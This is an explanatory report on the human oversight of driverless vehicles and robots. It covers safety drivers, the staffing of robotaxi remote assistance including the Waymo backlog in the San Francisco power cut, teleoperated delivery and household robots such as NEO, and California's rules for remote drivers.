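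The observers stayed on much of the fleet for more than a year. In July 2026, Aurora launched trucks built by International with nobody in the front seats, though a member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the back on some trips. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cites Morgan Stanley analysts who said that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved running their trucks without an observer. The analysts also called the empty cab the last significant milestone before commercial use. Investors therefore had their own reasons to want the observer removed, which are not evidence that the trucks had become safer.

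### What evidence should permit each step

Before moving from a closed course to public roads, a developer needs to show that its ADS and safety driver are safe together, but not yet that the ADS can drive safely alone. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) argues that a safety case for road testing must consider how the system is likely to fail and how well human supervisors actually handle those failures. The developer could test its safety drivers by having the ADS make deliberate errors on a closed course, late in a shift, and measuring how many they catch. Uber would have failed this standard before the crash because it did not reliably know how attentive its operators were.

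Before moving the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, a developer needs evidence that safety drivers no longer have to steer out of trouble, because a monitor in the passenger seat can only stop the car. The developer also has to show that stopping is usually safe, since a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

The next step, supervising from a following car or remotely, also depends on the connection. The company needs to know how often the link fails, how long a remote stop takes, and what a person outside the vehicle cannot see. Before it removes dedicated supervision, it needs evidence that the ADS can detect its own faults and reach a minimal risk condition, and that driving errors the ADS doesn't detect are rare enough to accept without anyone to correct them.

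How rare dangerous errors must be before a company removes the safety driver depends on the standard of comparison. If a safety driver catches 95% of dangerous errors, removing them multiplies the uncorrected errors by 20, so the software would have to make dangerous errors one-twentieth as often to keep the risk the same. A company could argue that this is too strict and that the software should be compared with the ordinary human drivers it will replace. That comparison is reasonable for a finished service, but it lets the company accept more risk than its supervised tests carried. Showing that an ADS meets either standard takes a great many miles of driving.

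Companies have published different kinds of criteria. Aurora uses a safety case, which it "closes" when it judges that the evidence supports every part of the argument. It did this for the new trucks before their July 2026 launch and, according to Lockridge, has used the same method to approve night driving and new routes. Edge Case, a company that reviews such arguments, called Aurora's well structured. This outside review is useful, but a well-structured argument can still rest on weak test results. Waymo's method, as described in 2020, is to review the results of all its safety tests for a particular operating area and then apply engineering judgment, so it has no single pass mark either. Tesla announced in posts on X that it had removed monitors in Austin, and the reports of that launch mention no threshold that the cars had met.

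PACCAR's request came from outside the company that built the ADS. PACCAR knew its trucks and had a reputation to protect, and it could insist on an observer even though Aurora considered one unnecessary. US regulators exercised less control than PACCAR did when the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. NHTSA asked developers for voluntary safety reports but did not publish any evaluation of them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

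### What changes when nobody is on board

Putting a supervisor in every vehicle is expensive. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 vehicle operators for 40 cars, more than six per car. A robotaxi company that needs an employee in each vehicle saves little on labour compared with a taxi firm, so it has a strong incentive to remove that person.

Removing the safety driver also changes which errors can lead to a crash. A safety driver can correct a mistake that the ADS has not noticed, such as treating a pedestrian as a stationary object, but a remote assistant who waits for requests will not learn of it. Passengers can't correct it either. BGR reports that Tesla's robotaxis do not respond when a passenger pulls on the steering wheel. This prevents a drunk or frightened passenger from causing a crash, but a passenger who sees the danger cannot steer away from it.

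Removing the people on board also prevents the mistakes they would make. In one earlier incident, the operator of an Uber test vehicle took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The automated driving system might have done better or worse.

One safety driver's mistakes are also independent of another's. If a software update introduces an error across a thousand cars, most of their safety drivers may notice it and take over, and their reports can warn the company within hours. Without safety drivers, every car that meets the same situation may make the same mistake until someone outside the vehicle notices, as with the software fault that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. A company that removes its safety drivers therefore needs another way to find errors the ADS doesn't report, such as searching its driving logs, and must be ready to take the whole fleet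 off the road when it finds one.

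## How many remote staff does a fleet need?

A driverless fleet still needs people to answer its requests for help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio depends partly on how autonomous the cars are, but also on the size of the fleet, the kind of help the cars need and how long the company is willing to let them wait.

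### One agent for 43 cars

The ratio shows that people aren't secretly driving most of the cars. Waymo's fleet covered more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars averaged 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 were moving at any given time. Seventy people could have steered at most about 4% of those cars, so the software must have done nearly all the driving.

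By the same guess, there was one agent for about every 23 moving cars. The ratio of one to 43 makes the workload look lighter than it is because it also counts parked and charging cars, which rarely need help.

Agent time per ride is more informative. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than 1.8 minutes of agent time on average. Agents spent even less time answering requests, since they also take breaks and wait for work. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or training, so the total staff must be much larger than 70.

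In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo classed its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but the letter includes both numbers needed to calculate the overall ratio. Waymo was presumably protecting more detailed figures, such as how many agents it assigns to each kind of request.

The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai treats the ratio of vehicles to remote assistants as a sign of progress. Its finance chief, Wang Haojun, said Level 4 companies should focus on scale and the remote assistance ratio, according to the investor news site Longport. In 2025, Pony.ai said one assistant could monitor up to 20 vehicles, and it aimed for 30 by the end of the year. On its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), when it had about 2,000 vehicles, the company said the ratio had "improved significantly" but gave no number.

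Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, said on that call that three people per 100 robotaxis keep daily operations running. He was answering a question that mentioned remote assistance, but his examples were about charging and parking at depots. The three people may not include any remote staff, so the figure doesn't show that Pony.ai has one remote assistant for every 33 cars.

KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving* reports the more modest claim that the number of staff per vehicle will not rise significantly as the fleet grows. If that ratio stays the same, doubling the fleet will double the number of staff needed.

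Baidu, another Chinese robotaxi company, has remote drivers in Wuhan who steer, brake and accelerate its cars when the software needs help, according to Stanford CIS. A remote driver can't help a second car until they finish with the first, whereas a Waymo agent may need only a few seconds to answer a question. Two companies with the same ratio of cars to remote staff could therefore rely on people to very different degrees.

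### A staffing example

Suppose that each of 3,000 cars requests help twice an hour, and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. These rates are invented because Waymo keeps its own confidential. The fleet would make 6,000 requests an hour, or 50 hours of work, so an average of 50 agents would be busy and a company with 70 on duty would have 20 free.

The spare agents cover chance variation in the number of requests. If requests arrive at random and independently of each other, about one in 200 will have to wait because every agent is busy. This figure comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to decide how many people to employ.

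By the same formula, a larger fleet can need fewer agents per car without better software. A fleet of 300 cars with the same request rate would keep five agents busy on average, but it would need 12 on duty to give about the same service, or one for every 25 cars. If the company grew to 3,000 cars, it would need only one for every 43, even if its cars still needed just as much help per mile.

Now suppose that something makes every car ask three times as often.

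| | Normal | Requests triple |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Agents needed to keep up | 50 | 150 |
| Requests that 70 agents can answer per hour | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Growth of the backlog per hour | None | 9,600 |

The backlog would start to grow at 9,600 requests an hour, but it could not do so for long, because there are only 3,000 cars. If each car stops while it waits and sends no other requests, the queue settles once 1,400 cars are still driving. Each of them sends a request every ten minutes, for a total of 140 a minute, which is as many as 70 agents can answer. The other 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, are stopped, and each waits about 11 minutes for an agent.

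To prevent this, the company would have to keep another 80 agents on duty at all times, who would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be cheaper to make the cars request help less often, take some of them off the road, or have waiting cars stop where they don't obstruct anyone.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

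Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many signals failed at once that requests spiked and a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion. When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

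The staffing example assumes that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption fails in a power cut, because cars all over the city run into the same problem within minutes. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days can therefore be badly short of agents during a power cut, even if it has enough to cover chance variation.

Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars made, how long they waited for a response or how many stopped in the road, so outsiders can't work out how many more agents it needed. The 7,000 crossings may include some that an agent confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how well the software worked without help.

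The backlog may also be only part of the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. A car without a connection can't get an answer, no matter how many agents are free. In its account, Waymo blames delayed responses and does not mention lost connections.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected a staffing problem before Waymo confirmed the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If six cars are stuck in a line, helping the second achieves nothing until someone has helped the first. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival would waste agents' time in such a jam, so the software that assigns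 requests needs to identify which car is blocking the others.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It began sending the whole fleet updates that give cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo said it had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

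In the staffing example, cutting requests by two-thirds relieves the agents as much as tripling their number would, for far less money. However, it removes a human check when intersections are most confusing. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, little is lost, but if they often corrected it, the update may have reduced traffic jams while increasing the risk of collisions. Waymo has not published how often agents changed a car's decision at a dark signal.

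The update also addresses only one cause of a surge. An earthquake, flood or fire could leave vehicles across a whole city needing remote help for other reasons, and Axios warned that hundreds of robotaxis might freeze in such a disaster. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

Other companies describe more general measures. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. On Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said that when demand sends many cars in the same direction, the company's dispatch software staggers their arrival at intersections. If one road is blocked, the software warns the whole fleet. These measures should reduce the number of cars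 that get into difficulty at the same time, although they can do less for cars already stuck. Both companies described their designs, but neither gave results from a citywide emergency.

### When a stopped car is in the way

Long waits matter much more when cars stop in harmful places. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such stops. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district, clustering in the travel lanes and blocking narrow streets. That year the city's transport agency also complained that robotaxis kept making unplanned stops in front of buses, light rail and streetcars. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

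The collected cases involving emergency services include the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance after the 2026 shooting in Austin, a delivery robot that got in the way of a fire truck, and a claim from a California hearing that an automated vehicle had kept police from reaching a mass shooting.

Tandon and colleagues argue that bringing a vehicle to a minimal risk condition lowers its own risk of crashing, on the assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. Ambulance crews often can't, because they make decisions within seconds and getting a car moved through remote assistance delays them and adds to their work. In the worked example, the crew might have to wait 11 minutes before an agent even looked at the scene.

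The collection shows that such obstructions have several causes, including bad weather, simultaneous failures and software that doesn't recognise an emergency scene. It can't show how common they are, because its cases come from news reports and official proceedings, which rarely cover a car that stops without causing trouble.

In July 2026, NHTSA issued a warning after identifying a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog. Most of this interference does not appear in crash statistics because it involves no collision, as when a vehicle blocks an ambulance. Later that month, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

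Under the SAE definition, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in a traffic lane. Smith proposes changing the definition, and has argued for four years that it needs a minimum standard for the stop. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. His argument makes staffing relevant to the level of automation, because a car that can't get out of the way without advice depends on somebody being free to give it.

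But a rule that cars must always clear the lane would also be dangerous. Tandon and colleagues list a case in which an automated vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until a person or system has confirmed that nobody is underneath it.

Better hardware solves part of the problem. Lou said the public would not accept a car that stopped on a fast road to wait for rescue, and that Pony.ai's cars have enough backup components to keep driving to a safe place if one fails. Backup components help when a sensor breaks, but a car with no faults can still block a police cordon because it can't interpret an officer's directions. Tandon and colleagues therefore want cars to recognise people with authority and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. They also recommend more remote guidance, which would lengthen the queue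 of requests. If a disaster in a city leaves many cars needing guidance at once, remote guidance will work badly unless the agents first answer the cars blocking emergency crews.

Ground teams and police officers also free stuck cars. Pony.ai said that its ground teams reach a car in difficulty within minutes, and a police officer moved the Waymo in Austin. A ratio of remote staff to vehicles leaves out this help, so a company whose cars often need the police could look efficient by that measure. Smith writes that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles.

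### Training, shifts and backup centres

The companies that replied to Markey also described how they organise their remote staff. The table compares their centres, working hours, and drug and alcohol testing.

| Company | Centres | Hours and breaks | Drug and alcohol tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week; lunch and other breaks | Before hiring and on suspicion |
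| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 8 hours 15 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks | No test mentioned; staff answer questions about sobriety and rest before each shift |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not stated | When someone shows signs of impairment |
| Nuro | United States | Not stated | Regular tests |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto, California | 7.5 hours of active work and an hour of breaks; at most five days in a row | Before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after accidents |
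| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Typically nine-hour shifts; agents can log out for a break at any time | Before hiring and on suspicion; 45% of agents at random every three months |
| Zoox | Several in the United States | Regular breaks, length not stated | Before hiring |

Waymo's random tests are fairly thorough. If each quarterly selection is independent of the last, about nine in ten agents will take at least one test in a year.

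The working hours are harder to judge because none of the letters gives error rates by hour of the shift. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. Aurora trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them report it without penalty. Long shifts may be less tiring for people who answer occasional requests than for people who watch a road continuously, but waiting for hours can also dull their attention.

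Training and hiring requirements also vary. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's staff begin with simulations, then help real vehicles on private roads and finally on public roads under supervision. Tesla prefers to recruit people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience. About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff are in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence and trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

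Waymo's agents must renew their certifications every six months, and its software lets each agent use only the tools they are certified for. This should prevent beginners from answering difficult questions, but it also makes the workforce less flexible. If only 40 of the 70 agents in the staffing example could answer questions about intersections, the team could handle at most 4,800 of those questions an hour, even if the other 30 agents were free. During a power cut, the queue for one kind of question could grow while agents certified for other kinds had little to do.

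Audits mostly check that a company follows its procedures. For its audit of Waymo, TÜV SÜD spent several days at one centre observing training and daily work, and assessed whether the agents' activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving. In describing the audit, Waymo does not mention whether it had enough agents for a citywide emergency. Tesla audits a selection of its own sessions every week, and takes staff off active duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge.

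If one of Waymo's centres has an outage, software reassigns its work to the others, which need enough spare agents to take it on. If the 70 agents in the example were spread evenly over four centres, losing one would leave 52 or 53, barely more than the 50 who are busy on average. May Mobility and Motional each have a single centre, so they rely more heavily on their vehicles being able to stop safely without help. Backup centres would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, because the surge came from the cars.

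### After a collision

Waymo's most senior agents, the Event Response Team, handle collisions. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH008, describes a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving up the next street with nobody inside. The child had got out of a car in the queue on the other side of the street and run into the road between two stopped vehicles.

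The child fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived.

A driver in the car would have got out, checked on the child and called for help. The remote agent could call for help but couldn't check on the child in person, and had to judge from a distance when the car could safely move. Waymo wrote to Markey that it designs its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms it. In Santa Monica, the car stopped in the lane and moved to the kerb only later, with the agent's directions. Waiting may well have been right, since an injured child was nearby. The NTSB has not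 published how much time passed between the impact, the 911 call and the move, so readers can't tell from its account how quickly the agent responded.

Incidents like this also affect staffing. An agent who spends half an hour on a collision could have answered 60 of the 30-second requests in the staffing example. With a separate team for serious incidents, a collision doesn't delay routine requests, and a 911 call doesn't wait behind a backlog of them.

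## How are early delivery and household robots run by remote staff?

Remote staff also run robots that deliver meals along pavements and robots that do housework. These machines move more slowly than cars but work much closer to people, and some handle people's belongings. Some operators pilot the robots with a game controller, while others wear a virtual-reality (VR) headset and see inside a customer's home.

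### Delivery robots

Coco, which began delivering in the Los Angeles area in 2020, used remote human pilots from the start. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that he had watched other companies spend years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployments. Coco decided to sell piloted deliveries immediately and use its growing fleet to train its autopilot. Marketplace (2023) reported that employees working from home steered the robots through dense city areas with Xbox controllers.

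According to R&D World, the robots' onboard software handles basic navigation, while a pilot watching live video over a mobile network performs the complex manoeuvres. Cracked pavements, missing kerb ramps, and pedestrians who kick a robot or block its way can all cause trouble.

Crossing a road is probably one of the hardest things a pilot does regularly. A robot at walking pace (3 mph) needs about seven and a half seconds to cross 10 metres, so the pilot has to judge beforehand whether a car will arrive or turn in that time. A robot that loses its connection on the pavement can usually stop, but one in the middle of the road needs software that can finish the crossing or return to the kerb without the pilot.

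Serve Robotics, a spin-off from Uber, put more emphasis on autonomy. An unsigned article, All Global News' *Serve Robotics*, reports that Serve would stop relying on remote operators within designated areas, whereas Coco and another company, Kiwibot, typically had operators oversee their deliveries. This is weak evidence. Serve still has human supervisors, and it lists their errors as a risk in a document for investors, along with errors caused by the network or the automation.

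How many robots each operator can handle largely determines whether these services save money. In its 2024 page *Empower cities, boost local economies, and delight customers with convenient delivery*, Coco aimed for more robots per pilot but gave no figure. BTW Media reports that Serve does not disclose how often its deliveries need remote help. Starship, another delivery company, claims that its robots run autonomously more than 99% of the time, according to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a page for investors. Sacra also reports that Serve aims to have operators drive less than 5% of its miles.

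Those two figures can't be compared directly, because one measures time and the other distance. Suppose a robot makes a one-mile trip at 3 mph, but an operator drives the hardest 5% of it at 1 mph. The operator is busy for three of the trip's 22 minutes, or 14% of the time. One operator could then cover at most seven moving robots, not the 20 you would get by treating 5% of the distance as 5% of the time. Even seven is optimistic, because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

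Coco has since moved closer to Serve's approach. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Coco 2 robot would operate fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers. The company still uses human workers, along with the robots' sensors, to track congestion. But in June 2026, a biography of Rash in Coco's *We’re Building the City of the Future* described the robots as "human-piloted". The biography may be out of date, or older robots may still have pilots.

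Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes. At that speed it covers 1.7 metres in 300 ms, compared with 40 centimetres at walking pace, and would hit something with about 19 times the energy. A pilot who had to take over while it was moving would face many of the same problems as a remote car driver.

### What NEO did by itself

1X opened orders for NEO, a two-legged household robot, on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day in a home. For a chore it didn't know, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely.

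It was less clear whether NEO would fold laundry by itself or under an employee's control. Jang and colleagues included folding laundry among the chores NEO would do from an owner's list, but 1X's product page used laundry as the example of a job for an expert. Customers could easily have expected the robot to work on its own when an employee would be controlling it remotely.

When Joanna Stern tested NEO for *The Wall Street Journal* around the time of the launch, a person in a VR headset controlled every task, as Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported. According to DroneXL (2025), NEO took over a minute to get a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes Stern's account that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher.

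Because a person was in control, those times measure the performance of NEO's body and the operator's equipment, not NEO's software. At the same pace, loading 30 items would take 50 minutes, so better software alone might not make NEO fast at housework. The test doesn't show what NEO could have done alone, but an operator did the fetching, which was one of the tasks 1X had promised NEO would do by itself when delivered.

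1X expected NEO to do most household tasks autonomously by 2026, according to *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* (Coacci, 2025). Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, later acknowledged that the quality would not be great at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. By June 2026, 1X was advertising that NEO "works autonomously by default", but on the same page it still offered early owners "basic autonomy" and expert sessions. "By default" describes NEO's normal operating mode and doesn't indicate how many chores it can finish. In July, Vargas (2026) was impressed by NEO's hands but wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

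### How many customers had one

In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, and that its first-year production of over 10,000 NEO robots had sold out in five days. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), however, a refundable deposit bought only a place on a waiting list for an invitation to purchase, with no promised date. At $200 each, 10,000 deposits come to $2 million, while 1X would receive $200 million if every depositor bought a robot outright.

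1X sent the first robots from the factory to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, and planned to ship to customers later in 2026. Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile for investors, reports that initial consumer deployments have started. Some customers therefore probably had a NEO by late 2026, but how many is unclear. 1X may have chosen the homes for early deployments because they suited the robot.

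### A factory robot that starts under human control

This arrangement is easier in factories, where a robot repeats one job in one place. In November 2026, the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) unveiled AIR, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, which it was testing with manufacturers. A human operator controls AIR when it starts a new job, so it does useful work from its first shift. The company records each run and trains AIR's software on the recordings until the robot can do the task itself, typically within a month. The operator then remains available for situations that are new to the robot.

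The announcement also reports 98% reliability in cable handling for an earlier machine, a two-armed industrial cell. If such a machine handled one cable a minute, it would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. An operator could deal with that many failures on each of several machines if the failures were quick to fix and did no damage. The 98% figure is the company's own, and the company has not shown that AIR performs as well as the older machine.

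A month of practice on one factory task is also very different from a session in a home, because kitchens have different cupboards and their owners may want the dishes put away differently.

### Touching people and falling over

A wheeled robot in trouble can usually just stop, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected.

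According to Coacci, Børnich thinks NEO is too light to seriously hurt anyone if it falls. Its low weight helps, but because NEO is tall, a fall could still cause harm even if it was walking slowly. If a robot of its height tipped over as stiffly as a pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 16 mph. This estimate is pessimistic, because a real robot would bend as it fell and NEO's padding would soften the impact.

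1X also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) of less than 250 for NEO. Crash testers calculate this number from how sharply a head decelerates and for how long:

HIC = (average deceleration in g)^2.5 × duration in seconds

The head injury criterion is calculated from the part of the impact that gives the highest value. An average acceleration of 50 g over 10 milliseconds gives about 180, while 100 g over the same time gives 1,000. The US standard for frontal car crashes allows 700 for an adult dummy, so a value below 250 would be reassuring. But 1X does not specify the impact on its product page. A low value for a swinging arm would be little evidence that a child would be safe if the whole robot fell on them.

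Contact is also dangerous when the robot stays upright, because an operator in a VR headset may see the robot's hand touch something without feeling it. As with ALOHA's fingers, many robot arms push harder the further the hand lags behind its commanded position. Suppose the operator moves the hand towards a shelf at 25 centimetres a second, and each centimetre of lag adds 5 newtons of force. If the picture takes 300 ms to arrive, the commanded position moves 7.5 centimetres past the point of contact before the operator sees the hand touch the shelf. The hand then presses with about 38 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 kg object, and the force keeps rising while the operator reacts.

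The robot therefore has to limit the force itself. If its controller caps the force at 10 newtons, the hand presses no harder than that, no matter how far the operator reaches or how slow the connection is. Better sensing allows a more useful limit. Vargas describes tactile sensing and force control in NEO's hands, which could let the robot grip a glass more gently than a saucepan.

Both NEO and AIR also have arms moved by tendons, which makes them light and lets them give way when someone pushes them. Embodied AI claims that AIR's safety comes from how it is built, not from software limits. The company designed the robot under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, and plans to obtain the European CE marking in 2027. Light arms reduce the force of a collision, but a knife in the robot's hand could still cut someone. A soft, light robot also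 needs software to keep it slow near people. 1X lists NEO's top hand speed as 8 metres a second, at which the hand would carry 256 times the energy it has at half a metre a second.

1X has restricted what NEO may do and where. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and Coacci adds that households with young children did not initially qualify for the early programme. These rules prevent some of the worst accidents, but somebody or something has to enforce them. If there is a sharp knife among the dirty dishes, either the operator has to leave it there or the robot has to recognise it and not pick it up.

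At launch, 1X promised that owners of its NEO robot could set a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home, which would leave nobody there to deal with an accident. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* notes that it is unclear what happens if NEO gets stuck, falls or knocks something over. An owner who is out can watch through the app but can't physically step in, for example to move a dog out of the way.

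Owners can end an expert's session at any time, according to AI News, but this may leave NEO without an operator while it is carrying a plate or leaning over an open dishwasher. To stop safely, a two-legged robot would have to keep its balance motors running, hold on to the object or put it down, and move into a stable posture, even when the internet connection has failed. 1X could build such a stop because NEO's onboard computer runs safety-critical functions. The safety specifications on its product page cover padding, joints, head injury and motors, but do not include a stop button.

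### Who can see into the home

An expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye height. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the experts are 1X employees in the United States and that they cannot connect whenever they like. The table lists the controls 1X has promised and the gaps that remain even if the controls work as described.

| Control | How it works | What it leaves open |
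|---|---|---|
| Consent to each session | The owner books a time, then lets the expert in by voice or phone | Guests and other residents may not have agreed |
| Coloured lights | Rings at the robot's ears change colour while an expert is connected | A visitor may not know what the colour means |
| Blurring | Software blurs people in the expert's view | The expert still sees the rest of the home, including letters on a table |
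| No-go areas | The owner marks rooms, such as a bedroom or bathroom, that NEO must not enter | NEO can't clean those rooms |
| Choice over data | The owner can decline to share data for training | An expert still needs live video to work |

Reports differ on some details. According to Smartmania, NEO never enters a no-go area, whereas Ynetnews' *NEO* describes these areas as off limits when the robot is under remote control. The difference matters to an owner who would let software clean the bathroom but doesn't want a stranger to see it. Ynetnews also describes blurring as being for people who don't want to appear, so they might have to ask for it.

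1X has a commercial reason to want more access than some owners will give. Børnich told Stern that the company can't improve the product without customers' data, though owners may opt out. 1X says in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build customer profiles. Privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee advises buyers in the same article to be very clear about how companies use and share such data.

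NEO's owner can also use a phone and a VR headset to pilot it from anywhere, which avoids showing the home to a 1X employee. But anyone who obtained the owner's login might be able to look around the home and move things in it, unless 1X requires further proof of identity.

Smartmania, Ynetnews and AI News present the privacy controls as 1X's claims, not as test results. Stern's test is independent evidence that people operated the robot, but other outlets' accounts of it cover chores and don't establish whether the privacy controls work. An outside tester could try to connect without the owner's permission and check whether blurring still works when someone appears in a mirror. Finding out what data 1X keeps after a session would be harder because it requires access to the company's systems.

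The pre-order terms do not mention remote operators, and they state that product information on 1X's site is not a warranty. Whether the contract requires 1X to provide the controls may therefore depend on its terms of sale, which it shows customers only when they buy the robot.

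## What do laws and standards require of remote operation?

A customer who lets a 1X employee remotely operate a robot in their home relies mainly on the company's promises. For vehicles on public roads, governments have begun to set rules for remote staff. These rules are usually stricter for people who drive a vehicle remotely than for people who advise its automated driving system (ADS). Most robotaxi companies in the United States say they use only advisers.

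### California's rules on who may do the work

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* defines remote drivers and remote assistants much as SAE does. Under both definitions the person only has to be outside the driver's seat, so an employee who brakes a robotaxi from the passenger seat could count as a remote driver.

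Remote drivers and remote assistants both need a valid driving licence, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV told the committee that a foreign licence counts, so the regulations let companies employ remote staff abroad. Staff must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. A company that uses remote drivers must tell the DMV which driving tasks they may perform and in what circumstances.

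Limits on working hours depend on the vehicle. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, the same limit that applies to drivers on board. The regulations set no limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles, although California's taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day.

The regulations do not set a maximum latency either, so the regulator has to judge how much delay is acceptable. A company that wants to test or deploy vehicles without a driver must state in its safety case the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures, but they would have to include them in a safety case for driverless operation in California.

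### How SB 1246 separates driving from assistance

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a remote driver to be in the United States and to hold a licence of the right class that is "valid for operation in California". It sets no such requirement for remote assistants.

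An earlier version of the bill required remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also set a minimum ratio of remote staff to passenger vehicles, which GovBuddy's summary gives as one to three. Infobae reports that Waymo has about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. At that ratio, those cars alone would have needed about 400 remote staff, while Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026.

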